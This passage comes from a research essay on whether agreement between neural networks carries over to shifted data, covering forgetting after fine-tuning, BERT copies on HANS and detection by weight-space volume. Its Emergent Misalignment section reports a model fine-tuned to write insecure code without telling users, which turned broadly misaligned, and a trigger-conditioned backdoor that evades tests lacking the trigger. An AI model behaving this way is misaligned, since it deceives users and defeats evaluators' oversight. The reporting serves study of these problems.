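The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 97.5 per cent becomes 1.96. It stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, where differences would otherwise look small.

With CIFAR-10 pictures as P and the same pictures with artificial fog as Q, a was 0.870 and b was −0.239. Two networks that disagree on 5 per cent of clear pictures should then disagree on about 12 per cent of foggy ones, and two that disagree on 10 per cent should disagree on about 19. The line accounted for 99.6 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.996). R² was at least 0.97 in six of the eight shifts in the main comparison. These six included satellite images and newly collected versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

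Accuracy followed nearly the same line as agreement, so one can fit the agreement line on unlabelled pictures from Q and use it to predict accuracy there. For a network with 95 per cent accuracy on clear pictures, the agreement line predicts 88.3 per cent in fog, and the line fitted to the accuracies gives 87.4. Across the shifts where the lines held, the method's predictions were off by at most about 2 points on average. The two lines matched only for neural networks. Other classifiers, such as random forests, sometimes produced two straight lines, but with different slopes.

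Two shifts did not follow the pattern. For Camelyon17, a collection of cancer tissue images from several hospitals, R² was only 0.23 for agreement and 0.26 for accuracy. For iWildCam, a set of wildlife camera photographs, it was 0.42 for agreement and 0.74 for accuracy. When agreement did not follow a line, accuracy tended not to either, so someone without labels can at least check agreement before relying on the prediction.

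Later work narrowed the claim for fine-tuned models. In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned large pretrained models several times each. The pattern appeared reliably when the runs started with different random weights in the final layer, but not when they differed only in the order or selection of the training data. Whether agreement under P predicts agreement under Q therefore depends partly on how the networks came to differ.

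### How both results can hold

A line fitted to networks of widely varying quality is of little use for comparing networks of equal quality. Baek and colleagues compared both weak and strong classifiers, and the strong ones did better under both distributions. The BERT copies, however, all scored within 1.2 points of one another on MNLI. On a line like the one for fog, that gap would correspond to about 1.4 points under Q, but the gap on the worst category of HANS was 50 points, so almost all of the variation there is scatter around any fitted line.

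Whether agreement carries over also depends on the kind of shift. Fog makes every picture harder to read, but a rule that works on clear pictures is usually still the best one to use. HANS consists of sentences on which a shortcut and a knowledge of grammar give opposite answers. Both rules do well on MNLI because it has few such sentences. If they made up 1 per cent of MNLI, disagreeing on half of them would add only half a percentage point to two copies' disagreement rate. The density-ratio bound allows a large increase in disagreement in this situation, and one occurred between MNLI and HANS.

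Agreement on the line makes disagreement under Q predictable, but not necessarily small. The line can fit perfectly even when every pair of networks disagrees more under Q than on the original distribution, as happened in fog.

### Distance on a new task and forgetting of old ones

More recent evidence concerns whether further training that changes a language model's outputs only slightly on one kind of prompt also changes them only slightly on others. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) compared two common training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and learns from a score, which in this study depended only on whether each answer was right.

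Researchers used either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They trained dozens of models with each method, varying the training settings, and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks, from common-sense reasoning to programming. Among models that did equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their earlier accuracy on these benchmarks, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning lost much more. The difference was largest for mathematics. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same pattern when tested on opening and closing drawers.

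Let f be the original model, g the model after training, and P the distribution of inputs for the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence KL_P(f‖g) predicted how much accuracy g lost on the old tasks, whichever method had produced g. For the language models, a quadratic fit had an R² of 0.71. They attribute the remaining variation to errors in estimating KL divergence and accuracy.

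To examine the relationship more closely, researchers trained a small network on 500 images of digits and 500 of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The digit task was to tell odd from even, so any digit of the same parity as the one pictured counted as correct. Before the further training, the network had learned to spread its answers evenly over the five correct digits.

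This leaves many equally accurate solutions at different distances from the original. Suppose f gives each even digit a probability of 0.2. A network that keeps these probabilities has zero KL divergence from f. A network that gives 0.96 to the digit 0 and 0.01 to each of the other four is just as accurate, but its KL divergence is about 2.1. One of the supervised training sets labelled every even image as 0 and every odd image as 1, so training on it moved the network towards a distant solution like this one.

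In this setting the quadratic fit had an R² of 0.96. No other measure did as well.

| Measure of change | R² for forgetting |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from f to g | 0.96 |
| KL divergence from g to f | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Changes in weights (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Changes in activations (two measures) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

Two further tests suggest that the distance matters more than the training method. When the researchers chose labels for supervised training that kept the network as close to f as possible while still allowing perfect accuracy, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. When they trained a network on answers from one already trained with reinforcement learning, both networks forgot similarly little.

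Reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original model because the model practises on answers that it already gives with some probability. On the chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues tested a method that learns only from the model's own correct answers, and it stayed as close as ordinary reinforcement learning. A method that learned from other models' right and wrong answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning. These results count against another group's suggestion that reinforcement learning stays close because it learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that reinforcement learning converges to the closest perfect solution under idealised conditions, which neural networks don't generally meet.

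The result is an empirical regularity and can't be a general law. The networks x and x + 50·max(0, x − 1) from the first section are identical between 0 and 1, so no measurement there can predict how far they differ above 1. The regularity must therefore come from how ordinary training changes a network. Shenfeld and colleagues say they can't explain why a larger change on the new task does more damage elsewhere. They tested reinforcement learning only on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and they measured forgetting by benchmark accuracy, which misses changes that cancel out. If old inputs are still available, measuring the distance on them is more direct.

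### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one subject can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about 20 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, including harmful advice and recommendations that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost no such answers.

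The fine-tuned model's code had also changed, so the two models disagreed on P as well as Q. A buyer who compared them on programming tasks would have found the insecure code but had little reason to expect the answers about enslaving humans.

A control experiment comes closer to the bank's problem. The researchers trained other copies on the same insecure code, but in conversations where the user asked for it for a computer security class. These copies did not become misaligned on the unrelated questions. Two models can therefore learn to write the same code but answer other questions differently, depending on the context in which they learned it. The researchers also trained a version to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a test without the trigger would have missed the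 problem.

KL divergence on the new task may be a useful warning, because a model whose outputs have changed a lot on that task is more likely to have changed on other inputs. But one number can't show whether the model has forgotten some facts or acquired a harmful behavior.

### Predicting where models will disagree

If disagreement between networks follows a pattern, a tester might learn the pattern on P and use it to find inputs under Q where the networks disagree. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) tried this with vision models in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*. They compared the models' internal representations rather than their outputs, so the result is only indirect evidence about functional distance.

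Each model's representations determine a picture's 50 nearest neighbours among the ImageNet training pictures. A model's agreement score for that picture is the average share of these neighbours that it has in common with each of the other models. If it shares 30 of its 50 neighbours with one model and 20 with another, the score is 0.5. A small network was then trained to predict this score from the first model's representation of the picture alone.

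On new ImageNet pictures, predicted and measured scores correlated at between 0.70 and 0.77, depending on the models. The researchers then applied a predictor based on CLIP, a widely used vision model, to other distributions without retraining it. The correlation was 0.71 to 0.72 on newly collected ImageNet pictures and 0.51 on a set called ImageNet-R. On nine other collections, ranging from aircraft to satellite images, it was between 0.41 and 0.66. When random noise was added to ImageNet pictures, the correlation fell from 0.73 at the lowest of five noise levels to 0.39 at the highest. Squaring these correlations shows that the predictor accounted for about 53 per cent of the variation at the lowest level and 16 per cent at the highest.

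The predictor could help a tester decide which pictures to run through several models first, but it becomes less reliable as the pictures differ more from the training data, which is where a tester would need it most. Predicted disagreement is also only weakly linked to outputs. Across nine collections, its rank correlation with a measure of one classifier's error on each picture averaged 0.21.

### Fifty transformers that nearly always agree

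In these studies, separately trained networks agreed most strongly on a mathematical task. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained 50 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from different random seeds. Each sorted elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b, into two classes by rank, a measure of how many rational solutions a curve has. The input was 128 numbers calculated from each curve. Konda used 80 per cent of the 62,298 curves for training and the rest for testing.

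Pairs of networks agreed on 99.2 per cent of the test curves on average, and every pair agreed on at least 98.8 per cent. Konda concludes that all 50 networks effectively compute the same function.

The networks agree so often mainly because they are nearly always right. They were wrong on about 0.9 per cent of test curves, so two of them could disagree on at most about 1.8 per cent. They disagreed on 0.8 per cent, so a typical pair shared only a little over half of its errors. The ratio of disagreement to error was about 0.9, which is higher than for the image classifiers on ObjectNet.

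The test curves also closely resemble the training curves. For 60.4 per cent of them, the training data included another curve with the same list of numbers and the same rank. One representative network was 99.7 per cent accurate on these curves and 98.9 per cent accurate on the 16.1 per cent that had no close relative in the training data, so it hadn't simply memorised the answers. But Konda doesn't report how often the 50 networks agreed on that smaller group, or measure agreement on any other distribution. Every curve's conductor, a measure of its complexity, was at most 10,000. Running the 50 networks on curves with larger conductors would show whether they still agree when the problem gets harder.

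Some evidence suggests that the networks would also agree on other distributions. In the representative network, several important neurons weight their inputs almost exactly as a known formula for estimating rank does. All 50 networks also give the most attention to the list positions that correspond to prime numbers, as expected if they used that formula. If they do use it, they should make similar predictions on new curves. But Konda analysed individual neurons in only one network, and attention is a rough guide to which inputs matter, because the positions that received the most attention were often not the ones that most affected the answer.

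Konda's 50 networks also show that networks in separate regions of weight space do not always behave differently. For any two of them, some weighted average of their weights gave a network with much lower accuracy. The networks started from different random weights, so this barrier may only reflect a different ordering of their hidden units. The barriers between the two groups of BERT copies were more informative, probably because all the copies started from the same pretrained weights.

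### How much of weight space behaves alike

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, a paper from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, introduces a way to estimate how common a network's behaviour is among all possible settings of its weights. The estimate, called the local volume, is the probability that randomly drawn weights would be close to the trained network's weights and produce similar behaviour on a chosen dataset.

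The method picks random directions in weight space and moves the weights along each one until the KL divergence from the original outputs reaches a limit, such as 0.01. It estimates the volume from these distances. Because the space has so many dimensions, the volume is extremely sensitive to distance. If the weights of one 1,000-weight network can move twice as far in every direction as those of another before reaching the limit, its volume is larger by a factor of 2^1,000, or about 10^301.

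The dataset plays the role of P, so the volume, like d_P, doesn't reflect differences on inputs that P doesn't cover. One could still use it to study whether agreement on P carries over to Q, by measuring how much the volume shrinks when the networks must also stay close under Q. If it shrinks only a little, most nearby weights that preserve behaviour on P also preserve it on Q. But training doesn't draw weights at random, so the result might not hold for trained networks.

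EleutherAI hoped the volume would help detect unusual behaviour, and tested it on models deliberately trained to be misaligned. Adding noise to the weights changed the misaligned models slightly less on average than the aligned ones, and the volume was a mediocre way to tell the two groups apart. Adding noise to activations worked much better. EleutherAI also tested how well the methods detected anomalous inputs, using a score where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The two volume-based methods scored 0.38 and 0.57, while the best activation-based method scored 0.76. EleutherAI has no current plans to continue this research.

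### When closeness carried over

Agreement carried over best when the new inputs called for the same rule as the old ones. New photographs of the same kinds of object, and the same photographs with fog added, changed how hard the task was but not what the networks had to recognise. Agreement carried over worst when the new inputs were rare in training and two rules that both worked on the old inputs gave different answers on them. Fine-tuned models that changed less on the new task also tended to lose less performance elsewhere, unless they had been trained to behave differently when given a trigger.

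Shenfeld and colleagues came closest to testing whether agreement on P causes agreement elsewhere. They chose labels that kept a small network as near as possible to the original on the new task, and it forgot less of the old one. But they measured forgetting by accuracy, not by the distance between the two networks on the old task. The studies of separately trained networks only compared them after training, so a common cause could have produced the agreement on both distributions. For example, the networks may have learned the same features, which made them agree on both clear and foggy pictures.

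The BERT copies could help separate these explanations. One copy, f, scored 5 per cent on the most variable category of HANS, and another, g, scored 55. An experimenter could train g to imitate f's outputs on MNLI sentences until their disagreement there falls from about 7 per cent to 3, then 1, then 0.3, and measure their disagreement on that HANS category at each stage. If closeness on P brings closeness elsewhere, the disagreement on the HANS category should fall from at least 50 per cent. If it stays near 50, imitating f on P has not replaced the rule that g uses on HANS.

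The next step would be to add a few HANS-like sentences to the text on which g imitates f, at rates from one in a thousand to one in ten. If the copies disagree on HANS because such sentences were missing, adding them should reduce the disagreement. MNLI pairs with many spelling mistakes would serve as a comparison, since they are also unfamiliar but don't create a conflict between grammar and the shortcut. If imitation on clean text makes the two copies agree more on the misspelt pairs but not on HANS, then unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain their disagreement on HANS. McCoy and colleagues have published the weights of all 100 copies, so the experiment would take little compute.
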